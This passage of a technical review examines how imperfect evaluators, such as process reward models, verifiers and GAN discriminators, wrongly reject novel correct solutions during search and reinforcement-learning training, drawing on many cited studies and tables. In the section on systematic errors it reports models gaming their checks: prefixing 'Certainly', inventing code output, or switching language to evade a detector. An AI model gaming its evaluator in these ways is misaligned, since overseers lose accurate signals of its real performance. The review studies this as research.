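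Joo and Klabjan (2026) proved in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that survival is bounded by a product of this kind when the evaluator's errors include random noise. Keeping more paths helps, because a search that keeps b paths fails only if at least b bad paths outrank every valid one. Generating more candidates is riskier, because it makes a valid path more likely to appear but also adds bad paths that might score highly by luck.

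Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimated when that risk outweighs the benefit. Let Δ be the true advantage of one good candidate over the bad ones, and σ the size of the random error in every score. The best-looking of n − 1 bad candidates gets a lucky bonus of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). The bonus exceeds Δ once the number of candidates passes

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

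If Δ is three times σ, that happens at about 91 candidates. If the evaluator marks a good candidate down for being unfamiliar, so that its effective advantage falls to σ, it happens at fewer than three. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since real searches keep several paths and often have more than one good candidate.

Dalal and colleagues tested two scorers with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model. A four-path search for predictable text changed accuracy by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points compared with no search. In one biology problem, the search dropped the path to the right answer because it scored 0.009 lower than a wrong path. When the scorer was a process reward model, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Familiarity alone is therefore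 a poor guide, but a trained evaluator can be useful, at least in a narrow search.

### Guided search against repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes complete solutions independently. They fine-tuned two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems graded from Level 1 to Level 5. An outcome verifier estimated the chance of reaching the right answer from a partial solution, and a process verifier estimated whether the steps were correct. To test DeepSeekMath and its verifiers on unfamiliar problems, they left either Level 4 or Level 5 out of the training data, then tested on the missing level.

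Yu and colleagues compared the coverage of guided search and repeated sampling, giving both methods the same number of complete solutions. Guided search did better at one solution, but repeated sampling did better at 32 with both generators, both datasets and both verifiers. The table gives the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath.

| Test problems | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 | Process verifier, 1 solution | Process verifier, 32 |
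|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Leaving a level out of training widened the outcome verifier's deficit at 32 solutions by 6.5 points on Level 4 and 8.9 on Level 5. The process verifier's deficit changed by only 2.3 and 1.3 points. Difficulty had a larger effect on the outcome verifier, whose deficit grew by almost 21 points from Level 1 to Level 5 when training included every level.

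A missing difficulty level is also a mild form of novelty, because the problems still come from the same kinds of competition and their solutions look much like those at other levels. The generator had missed the same training as the verifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the verifier's unfamiliarity. The test set had only 500 problems across the five levels, so 6.5 points on Level 4 is probably fewer than ten problems.

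Yu and colleagues examined searches that used the outcome verifier to keep 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They had the generator complete each partial solution several times, and counted the partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer. Between 77% and 89% of failed searches, depending on the setting, had discarded all their valid paths at some step. In the rest, the generator had failed to produce a valid path. Like training labels made from repeated completions, this test can miss valid but unusual paths and count faulty ones that happen to reach the right answer.

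When Yu and colleagues raised the number of candidate first steps to as many as 256, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the verifiers' success at keeping a valid one rose only slightly, leveled off or even fell. In the full searches, most failures occurred where few of the candidates were valid.

Coverage favors repeated sampling, because 32 independent solutions vary more than 32 solutions from one search, many of which share their early steps. Coverage is the right measure for someone who can check every solution exactly, as with formal proofs. Anyone else has to choose one solution, and the evaluator can reject the correct one at that point. But the comparison favored guided search in another way, because guided search generated eight candidate steps for each path it kept and so used far more computation per finished solution.

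Yu and colleagues also tried two ways of relying less on the outcome verifier. The first picks candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. At the most random setting they tried, a candidate scored 1 was about 1.1 times as likely to be picked as one scored 0. This nearly uniform sampling kept a valid path more often than picking the highest-scoring candidates did, by 11.2 points on each of the levels left out of training and by 1.6 on GSM8K. Part of the gain may come from variety, since a selection succeeds if any of its eight paths is valid, and the eight highest-scoring paths may be nearly identical.

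The second remedy completes each partial solution once and has the same verifier score the finished version. Ranking by that score alone improved selection by 1.7 to 6.0 points, while averaging it with the original score made selection slightly worse on MATH. Both remedies were measured at single pruning steps, so the gains don't show how much either remedy would raise the success rate of complete searches.

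### Results with stronger evaluators

Yu and colleagues did not test larger verifiers or more training data. Later studies did, and they measured the accuracy of the final answer, so a correct sample counted only if it was selected.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, paired a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model with Qwen's process reward model on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8 selection reached 72.7% accuracy and the best guided search reached 71.9%. The difference could be chance, but the search generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight samples was right on 79.8% of problems, so selection lost about seven percentage points. The reward model's scores correlated with final correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier, so pruning early is riskier than choosing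 among finished solutions.

Guided search can also beat majority voting at large sample sizes. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used an evaluator trained on 2.5 million reasoning traces to guide a small DeepSeek model on competition problems. With 256 generations, guided search scored 45.7%, compared with 43.2% for majority voting weighted by the evaluator's scores and 39.7% for plain majority voting. The search pruned only after every 4,096 tokens and kept half of the candidates each time, so errors had few chances to compound. The training data probably mattered too, because guided search scored only 40.2% when Qwen's process reward model replaced the new evaluator.

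*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest recent test on unfamiliar subjects. The test used the same Qwen process reward model to guide a small Qwen math model, and treated MATH as familiar to the reward model and four other benchmarks as unfamiliar. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the five benchmarks.

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench (math) | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA |
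|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided sample | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 |
| Majority vote of 25 samples | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 |
| Beam search by step scores, top-scoring answer | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| Same search, majority vote of its finished solutions | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 46.7 |
| Beam search by predicted outcome | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 |
| Random acceptance, then majority vote | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 |

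On science and common-sense questions, beam search guided by step scores did worse than a single unguided sample. Voting among its finished solutions recovered 17 points on ScienceQA, which means many correct answers had survived the pruning and were missed only in the final choice. Unfamiliar subjects can't be the whole explanation, because the outcome predictor was also trained only on math and still helped. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that a step verifier can give high scores to steps that merely restate the problem, which is wrongful acceptance rather than wrongful rejection.

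Their own method, in the last row, builds five solutions separately and accepts each proposed step with a probability that depends on its scores. A misranked step can therefore still be accepted, and a mistake in one solution doesn't affect the others. Joo and Klabjan instead changed beam search to favor paths that differ from each other. With 64 paths, this raised a Phi model's accuracy on MATH problems from 66.4% to 70.2%. But they measured the differences with the evaluator's own features, which may not distinguish a new approach from a familiar mistake.

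A search can also return to a path it has left. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) proved in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that small scoring errors can accumulate over a long generation, and that occasionally erasing steps at random prevents this for a broad class of errors. In their basic example, every score is within a small factor of the correct value. But a score of 0.02 for a path that deserves 0.9 is too low by a factor of 45, so a search guided by it would still seldom choose that path. Random acceptance has a similar limit. Even at the most lenient setting Fadeeva and colleagues tested, a step scored 0.02 has at most a 2% chance of acceptance each time the generator proposes it.

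## What wrongful rejection does to a generator in training

When an evaluator rejects a good candidate during a search, the generator can still propose the same idea next time. In training, the evaluator's scores change the generator, so a rejection also affects how often it proposes that idea again.

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train a generator on an evaluator's scores. The generator attempts each problem several times, the evaluator scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely.

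### One group of eight attempts

A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt i gets reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

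Suppose a generator makes eight attempts at a problem. One is correct and uses a new method, and the other seven are wrong. If the evaluator scores all eight correctly, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each wrong one gets about −0.38. If the evaluator rejects the correct attempt too, all eight rewards are zero, so the advantages are also zero and the generator learns nothing from the problem.

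The outcome is worse if the evaluator rejects the new solution and accepts another attempt. The accepted attempt gets +2.65, whether or not it is right, and the new solution gets −0.38, the same as a rejected wrong answer. The penalty grows as the evaluator accepts more of the other attempts.

| Attempts accepted, of eight | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of the rejected new solution |
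|---|---|---|
| 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When an evaluator wrongly rejects a new method, training pushes the method's probability down most strongly on problems that the generator already solves reliably in a familiar way. Accuracy on those problems hardly falls, so accuracy figures won't show that the new method is being lost.

On hard problems, wrongful rejection harms the generator mainly by depriving it of feedback, because it learns only from groups of attempts that contain both accepted and rejected ones. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts is mixed in this way as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that the evaluator accepts an attempt. If 1% of attempts are correct and the evaluator makes no mistakes, 7.7% of groups of eight are mixed. If all the correct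 attempts use a new method and the evaluator accepts only 5% of them, 0.4% of groups are mixed, so the generator needs about 19 times as many groups to get the same number of mixed ones.

### Rare solutions can disappear under a perfect evaluator

Training can eliminate rare correct solutions even when the evaluator makes no mistakes, so a loss of variety is not in itself a sign of wrongful rejection. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) traces this to the training objective, which rewards the total probability of correct solutions regardless of how the generator divides it among them. Random sampling then favors solutions that are already common, because the generator samples them more often and each sample raises their probability further.

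Take two approaches to a problem, with probabilities π₁ and π₂ and advantages A₁ and A₂. With K attempts per group and a learning rate η, the expected change in log(π₁/π₂) after one update is

ηK(A₁π₁ − A₂π₂)

Lochab and colleagues prove this for two correct approaches that the evaluator accepts, so that A₁ and A₂ are equal and positive. The more common approach then gains on the other. The same algebra applies if the evaluator accepts the first approach and wrongly rejects the second. A₂ is then negative, and the first approach gains on the second even if the second was more common to begin with.

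Once an approach's probability falls far below 1/K, the generator rarely samples it, and Lochab and colleagues consider recovery unlikely. An approach with a probability of 0.01%, for example, would appear in about one of every 1,250 groups of eight samples.

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often an update strengthens some solutions when a rare one has not appeared in the group. Suppose half of a generator's attempts are correct, but only 1% of all its attempts use a particular rare approach. By the paper's formula, 92% of groups of eight will have mixed rewards and no example of that approach. The figure is 49% for groups of two, because many of them have equal rewards and cause no update, and 8% for groups of 256, because the rare approach usually appears.

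In their experiments, a generator trained with groups of eight did better on a single attempt than one trained with groups of two, but had lower coverage at 256 attempts. Giving less weight to problems with high success rates raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average math coverage at 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured diversity among correct solutions directly and found that three measures of it fell on all six math benchmarks after GRPO training.

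These formulas treat each solution as a separate option, but a network uses the same weights for every problem. Rewarding a method on one problem can therefore make it more likely on another, and rejecting it can presumably make it less likely elsewhere too. Plyusov and colleagues found that coverage could fall even on mazes with only one correct path, where the drop can't come from competition between correct solutions to the same maze.

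A correct evaluator at least rewards a rare solution when it appears. In the group of eight above, the new solution got an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible. An evaluator that always rejects the solution removes this chance of recovery.

### Errors that strike at random

The most reassuring theory assumes that errors are random. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled GRPO with an evaluator that rejects every correct attempt with one fixed probability and accepts every wrong attempt with another. They summarize such an evaluator by Youden's index:

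J = 1 − (rate of wrongful rejection) − (rate of wrongful acceptance)

A perfect evaluator has J = 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has J = 0. In the simplest version of the model, the share p of wrong attempts changes as

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign decides the direction of learning. If J is positive, wrong attempts eventually die out, and errors by the evaluator affect only how long that takes. If J is negative, the wrong attempts take over.

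Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts at each. They flipped unit-test verdicts at random during training, then used correct verdicts to measure accuracy on other problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of those other problems.

| J | Right attempts rejected | Wrong attempts accepted | Accuracy after training |
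|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicted it would. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they don't show whether the noisy evaluators would eventually have produced equally good generators.

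At J = 0.3, wrongful acceptances do more harm than wrongful rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this to the speed of learning late in training, but their own result for that stage suggests that wrongful rejections are worse. As the generator nears perfect accuracy, its share of wrong attempts shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the evaluator never rejects a correct attempt, and only to 1/t if it does.

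The difference is easier to explain early in training. When most attempts are wrong, an evaluator that errs only by rejecting gives nearly all of them the same reward, so σ(p) is small and J/σ(p) is large. At 12.8% accuracy, learning under the equation is 2.3 times as fast as with an evaluator that errs only by accepting. In groups of eight, it is only about 25% faster, because many groups contain no accepted attempt. Learning is equally fast with the two evaluators at 50% accuracy, and above that wrongful rejections should slow it more. The rule that wrongful acceptances do more harm at equal J may therefore hold mainly for generators that usually fail.

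Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training tolerated considerable random error. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming problems and reversed every test result for a random 20% of groups. Average reward stayed within one point of the reward from training without errors, though the confidence interval allowed for a loss of nearly three points. They drew new errors each time the generator was given a problem, which they note does not model persistent blind spots.

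An evaluator that rejects unfamiliar candidates has this kind of blind spot. If it rejected 70% of correct attempts at random, correct attempts using a new method would still earn a reward 30% of the time, more often than wrong answers would. But if it rejects the new method every time, the method will never earn a reward, however long training continues.

J can be positive overall but close to zero for unfamiliar candidates and negative on some problems. In the worked example at the start, the evaluator accepted 42% of good candidates and 1% of bad ones, so J was 0.41 and the theory predicts slower but successful learning. J was 0.82 for familiar candidates and 0.05 for unfamiliar ones. On a problem where the evaluator never accepts a correct method but accepts 1% of familiar wrong answers, J is −0.01, and training slowly favors the wrong answers.

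### Errors that depend on the form of an answer

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which can be checked exactly, and deliberately added errors to the check, including format errors involving the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed equation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a close relative of GRPO, then tested each trained model on 500 new sums.

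| Error built into the check | Qwen3-1.7B, % right | OLMo3-7B, % right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that contain the marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers that lack the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
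| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% of the sums right at the same sampling setting.

The two random-error rows have the same J, but OLMo did worse with wrongful rejections and Qwen did slightly worse with wrongful acceptances. Both models were above 50% accuracy for much of training, so only OLMo's result fits the calculation above.

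The wrongful acceptances did the most damage when the model could learn to trigger them. It learned to put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound working, which earned a full reward and left little reason to improve. To trigger the "python" error, it wrote code and then made up the output, so training rewarded a habit that produced wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues trained further models with different three-word trigger phrases. When a phrase tended to accompany wrong answers, accuracy collapsed if the phrase was common at the start, but the models generally stopped using it if it was rare.

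The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided check accepted fewer wrong answers at first. Models trained with the one-sided check apparently learned to aim too high or too low.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that systematic rejections delay learning, much as random errors do. When the check rejected answers with the LaTeX marker, the models stopped using it and then improved almost as usual. The conclusion fits less well for OLMo when the check rejected answers without the marker. After 500 steps, that run was still almost nine points below the one with no errors, so if this was a delay, it lasted longer than the training run. Even with 16 attempts per sum, OLMo's coverage was 90.0%, compared with 96.2% in the run with no errors.

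#### Rejecting every answer in English

In a more extreme test, the check rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. At first it wrongly rejected nearly all correct answers, but the rate fell quickly because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify its text. Both models then learned to do the sums, after a longer delay than with the format errors.

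Gupta and Joshi cite Egashira and colleagues for the claim that rejections spanning a whole domain produce a plateau, where accuracy stops improving below its usual level. Gupta and Joshi separately mention the switch to Chinese as an example of a model learning its way around an error. The English experiment showed a delay, and the plateau claim comes from an argument that Egashira and colleagues make after the experiment but did not test. They reason that if a check rejects every answer to the questions in some domain, training on that domain can do no better than plateau, because it provides no useful signal.

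A second error in the evaluator can change the effect of wrongful rejection. Egashira and colleagues combined the rule that rejects English with the one that accepts anything containing "Certainly", and rejection took priority when both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese, where the English word was of little use, and its learning was only delayed, while OLMo's accuracy collapsed completely.

### When the evaluator rejects the content

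The models recovered because the check accepted the same sum in another form. They could already produce that form, at least occasionally, so training had something to reward. A new proof method may have no alternative form that the evaluator accepts. Rewriting the proof in standard notation will help if the notation caused the low score, but if the method caused it, every version that keeps the method will also score low.

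The likely result depends on what else the evaluator accepts:

| What the evaluator rejects | Best correct alternative it accepts | Likely effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer in one format | The same answer in another format | A delay |
| A correct solution by a new method | A correct solution by a familiar method | Accuracy recovers, but the new method becomes rarer |
| The only method that works | None | No progress, or a drift toward wrong answers that it accepts |

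Egashira and colleagues' experiments support only the first row. The other two are inferences from how the updates work. The experiments measured the share of right answers, and by that measure the effect in the second row would look like a harmless delay. To detect a loss of methods, researchers would need to count the different methods among the correct solutions before and after training.

In a clean experiment, the evaluator would reject one correct method on every attempt, accept other correct methods, and never accept a wrong answer. None of the studies described here did that, but some came closer than the experiment on sums.

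In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Correct answers to those problems then never earned a reward, however the model wrote them. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Coverage with two or more attempts fell below that of the untrained model. This supports the third row, although the check also rewarded the wrong answers.

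Wrongful rejections by a rule-based checker can also lower a generator's final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a run that ended at 51.8% accuracy, compared with 54.5% when a small second model, TinyV, re-examined the rejections. Those rejections mostly concerned format and notation, so the generator could probably have learned to avoid them, but it still did not make up the difference.

### Correct answers that lose a vote

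The closest direct evidence comes from training without reference answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, a generator answers each problem many times, the most common answer becomes the reference, and every other answer gets no reward. The evaluator therefore rejects correct answers that the generator seldom gives, which is close to rejecting them for being unfamiliar.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through this kind of training, with 64 answers per vote. Across three models, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while the models learned to solve only 0.7%. Average accuracy did not reveal these losses. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 43.9% to 52.1% on MATH-500 even though its accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems, mostly because it became more consistent on problems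 it could already solve.

On the problems that Llama lost or never solved, the correct answer won the vote in about 58% of the early steps but almost never in the last third of training. Problems that deteriorated rarely recovered. Lin and colleagues also report that the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the winning answer was still changing often, and 3.3% after the winning answer had settled.

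The vote also rewarded a wrong answer each time it rejected the correct one, so wrongful rejection was not the only cause. Another experiment helps separate the two effects. It gave a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes while the vote was unstable. This raised Llama's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 27.6%, and two Qwen models gained about two points each. Rejecting minority answers outright had evidently lowered accuracy, though the change also rewarded wrong minority answers and gave the majority answer less weight.

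The damage depended heavily on the model. For Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was correct at the start on most MATH-500 problems, and accuracy fell on only 0.8% of them. A correct answer given 41% of the time is also far from novel. A correct answer that appears in only 1% of samples would lose every vote from the start, and it wouldn't receive the small reward for minority answers.

### Adversarial training

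In a generative adversarial network, the discriminator's score is a smooth function of the generated sample, so training can compute which small changes to the sample would raise the score and adjust the generator to make them. Depending on the loss, even a sample with a very low score can provide useful information.

Let D = σ(z) be the discriminator's score for a generated sample, where z is the logit. In the original formulation, the generator minimizes log(1 − D). An alternative is to minimize −log D. Differentiating each with respect to the logit gives

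d/dz log(1 − D) = −D and d/dz (−log D) = −(1 − D)

Both derivatives are negative, so both losses push the logit up, but by very different amounts.

| Discriminator's score D | Size of the push with log(1 − D) | Size of the push with −log D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (Goodfellow et al., 2014), which introduced these networks, notes that the generator's early samples are so unlike the training data that the discriminator confidently rejects them. The generator then barely learns if it is trained to minimize the log-probability that the discriminator is correct. The paper therefore recommends a different loss, which Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes as having the generator maximize the log-probability that the discriminator is mistaken.

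The remedy works for a generator that is producing noise. For a good sample of a new kind, it turns a weak push into a strong one, and the push is toward whatever the discriminator takes for real data. With the first loss, a confident rejection leaves the new sample almost alone. With the second, training steadily makes it more like the existing collection. (The generator's full gradient also depends on how fast the logit changes as the sample changes, so either push can fade where the discriminator's response is flat.)

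Arjovsky and Bottou analyzed the second loss in 2017. As *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) sets out the decomposition, when the discriminator is the best possible, the part that matters to the generator is

KL(p_g ‖ p_data) − 2 JS(p_data ‖ p_g)

Here p_g is the distribution of generated samples, p_data is the distribution of the training data, and KL and JS are two measures of how far apart distributions are. The JS term has the wrong sign, so minimizing it pushes the distributions apart and makes training unstable. The KL term penalizes the two ways of departing from the data very unequally.

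If a generator matches its training data except that it never produces one kind of sample that makes up 1% of the data, the KL term is 0.010. If it instead devotes 1% of its output to a kind that makes up only 0.001% of the data, the term is 0.059, about six times as large. The term would be infinite if the data contained no such samples. So the loss penalizes a generator more for producing samples that are rare in the data than for leaving out a kind the data contains, and the review links this imbalance to a lack of diversity in the samples.

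This is fine if the aim is to imitate the collection, but it becomes a fault when developers use resemblance to existing designs or molecules as a substitute for quality. A text generator picks discrete tokens, so developers can't pass this gradient straight through to it. They can instead use the discriminator's score as a reward, in which case the arithmetic for groups of attempts applies.

### Retraining the evaluator on what it let through

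The cases so far mostly involve a fixed evaluator, but developers often retrain the evaluator as the generator changes. Rad and colleagues allow error rates to vary over time in their equation, but they leave it to later work to study how a generator and evaluator change together.

Adversarial training contains a severe version of this loop, because the discriminator keeps learning from new samples all labeled "fake". *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) examines the consequences for robots that learn from expert demonstrations. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's behavior from the robot's, and its score becomes the robot's reward. At first the robot fails, so treating its behavior as a negative example is reasonable. Later it often succeeds, but those successes still count as negatives. The discriminator can then tell them from the expert's only by irrelevant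 features such as lighting, and it ends up giving low rewards whatever the robot does.

Xu and Denil instead treated the robot's behavior as unlabeled and used positive-unlabeled learning, as SyntheFormer does for crystals. Their method subtracts an assumed share of successes from the negative examples when it computes the loss. It clearly outperformed a strong version of the standard method on a benchmark and two robot manipulation tasks. But it identifies successes by comparing the robot's behavior with the demonstrations, so a success that looks nothing like a demonstration could still get a low reward.

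With language models, developers might more typically have people label the outputs that the evaluator accepted and discard the rest. In the earlier worked example, the evaluator accepted 26 of 1,000 candidates, only one of them unfamiliar. Labeling all 26 would reveal the 10 wrongful acceptances but none of the 22 wrongful rejections. Retraining on those labels can correct only wrongful acceptances, so the evaluator will tend to become stricter. If the developers also add the rejected candidates as bad examples without checking them, 19 good unfamiliar candidates enter the training data with the wrong label, and retraining explicitly teaches the evaluator to reject them.

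Meanwhile, the generator produces fewer unfamiliar good candidates. Suppose each new version learns to imitate the good candidates that the evaluator accepted, with familiar and unfamiliar ones in the same proportions. In the same example, 20 of the 38 good candidates (53%) are unfamiliar. The evaluator accepts 5% of those and 83% of the familiar ones. The unfamiliar share of good candidates falls to 6% after one round, 0.4% after two, and about 0.02% after three. This assumes that the evaluator stays the same. The decline would be faster if it became stricter.

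The two changes reinforce each other. As the generator produces fewer unfamiliar candidates, fewer can reach the evaluator's next training set, so its scores for them rest on even less evidence. The evaluator's accuracy on current outputs may improve throughout this process, because those outputs no longer include the candidates it misjudges.

Training by majority vote is a fast version of this loop, since each new set of answers determines the next set of references. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the generator's reward kept rising.

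Correcting the evaluator late in this process may not bring the lost solutions back. In Rad and colleagues' model, training can't create a type of solution whose probability is zero. After the three rounds above, the unfamiliar solutions would still be possible, but only about one in 500 groups of eight correct attempts would include one. Even a perfect evaluator could then reward them only rarely, so developers would need an earlier version of the generator, or examples from elsewhere, to make them common enough for training to reinforce.

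## Sending doubtful candidates to a stronger judge

A wrongful rejection does little harm if a better judge sees the candidate before the system discards it. That judge might be a large language model that reasons at length, a human expert or a laboratory experiment. Each costs far more per candidate than the evaluator, so developers need a rule for choosing which candidates to send. A common rule uses the evaluator's score. For example, the system might accept candidates above 0.8, reject those below 0.2 and send the rest to the judge.

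### What a score band sends

There is a good argument for such a band. Suppose the score p is the true probability that a candidate is good, a wrong verdict costs 1, a call to the judge costs c, and the judge is always right. Accepting the candidate costs 1 − p on average and rejecting it costs p. The call is worth making when the cheaper of these two costs more than the call:

min(p, 1 − p) > c

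With c = 0.2, this gives the band from 0.2 to 0.8.

The argument depends on p being the candidate's true probability. In the worked example at the start, all 974 rejected candidates scored 0.02. That score is outside the band, so none of them go to the judge and the 19 good unfamiliar ones stay rejected. The only candidates that could fall in the band are among the 26 accepted ones, so consulting the judge could only make the system stricter.

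The band does work for ambiguous candidates. If a proof resembles thousands of earlier ones, half of which were wrong, it scores about 0.5 and goes to the judge. But a proof with nothing similar in the training data may score 0.02, and the system rejects it without sending it to the judge.

An evaluator trained on a balanced set is a partial exception, because its fallback score of about 0.5 is within the band of scores referred to the stronger judge. But an unfamiliar candidate that scores low for another reason still won't be referred.

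Widening the band to reach a score of 0.02 would require the system in the example to send all 974 rejected candidates to the stronger judge to find 22 good ones. If it could send only 99, picking rejected candidates at random would find about two good ones, while picking the 99 unfamiliar ones would find 19.

The same point holds if missing a good candidate is much worse than making an extra call. Suppose it is as bad as making 50 wasted calls. At a score of 0.02, a call then just breaks even, and the score gives no reason to prefer one rejected candidate to another. But 19% of the unfamiliar candidates are good, so checking one is worth nearly ten calls on average, while checking a familiar one is worth about a sixth of a call. The system needs a second signal to tell unfamiliar candidates from familiar ones.

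| Signal | What the system measures | Extra cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of the scores from several evaluators | One more evaluation per extra member |
| Distance | How far the candidate's features lie from the training data | One pass through a feature model |
| Gaussian-process output layer | An uncertainty factor computed along with the score | Very little |
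| Repeated sampling | Spread of several verdicts from one judge | One more call per repeat |
| Stated interval | Width of the range a judge gives around its score | A slightly longer answer |

### Disagreement among several evaluators

An ensemble is a set of evaluators trained for the same task with some random variation. If n members give a candidate the scores s₁ to sₙ, with mean s̄, their disagreement is the standard deviation

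u = √((1/n) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²)

and the system sends the candidate when u exceeds a threshold. This works if the members make different guesses where they lack data.

Ensemble members often make the same guess about an unfamiliar candidate. Suppose five members fall back on a base rate of 2% and score an unfamiliar proof 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.0014. For an ambiguous proof scored 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, it is 0.14. Scores near zero have little room to vary, which explains part of the difference, but the standard deviation of the logits is still about eight times as large for the ambiguous proof. Routing by disagreement would then send the stronger judge much the same candidates as routing by score band.

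Ensemble members trained on one dataset share blind spots because they learn from the same base rate and labels. If those labels mark unusual candidates as bad, every member learns to reject them. Members are most likely to disagree when they extrapolate, because the data only loosely determine the slope at their edge, and different members may continue the trend in different directions.

Ensemble members are even more alike when they start from the same pretrained model. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built an ensemble by copying one pretrained language model several times. They gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer, then fine-tuned the whole copy on a random half of the human comparisons between summaries. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the members' predicted probabilities that the first summary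 in a pair was better.

The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members predicted its errors poorly. To measure those errors, Gleave and Irving generated labels with a reward model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the correct probability for every pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 at best. When they used disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label, the resulting model was no better than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

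In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested that explanation by pretraining five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes. They fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had similar accuracy on familiar data, but when two with different pretraining were used to pick the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time. Ensembles that varied the pretraining also selected better summaries than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning.

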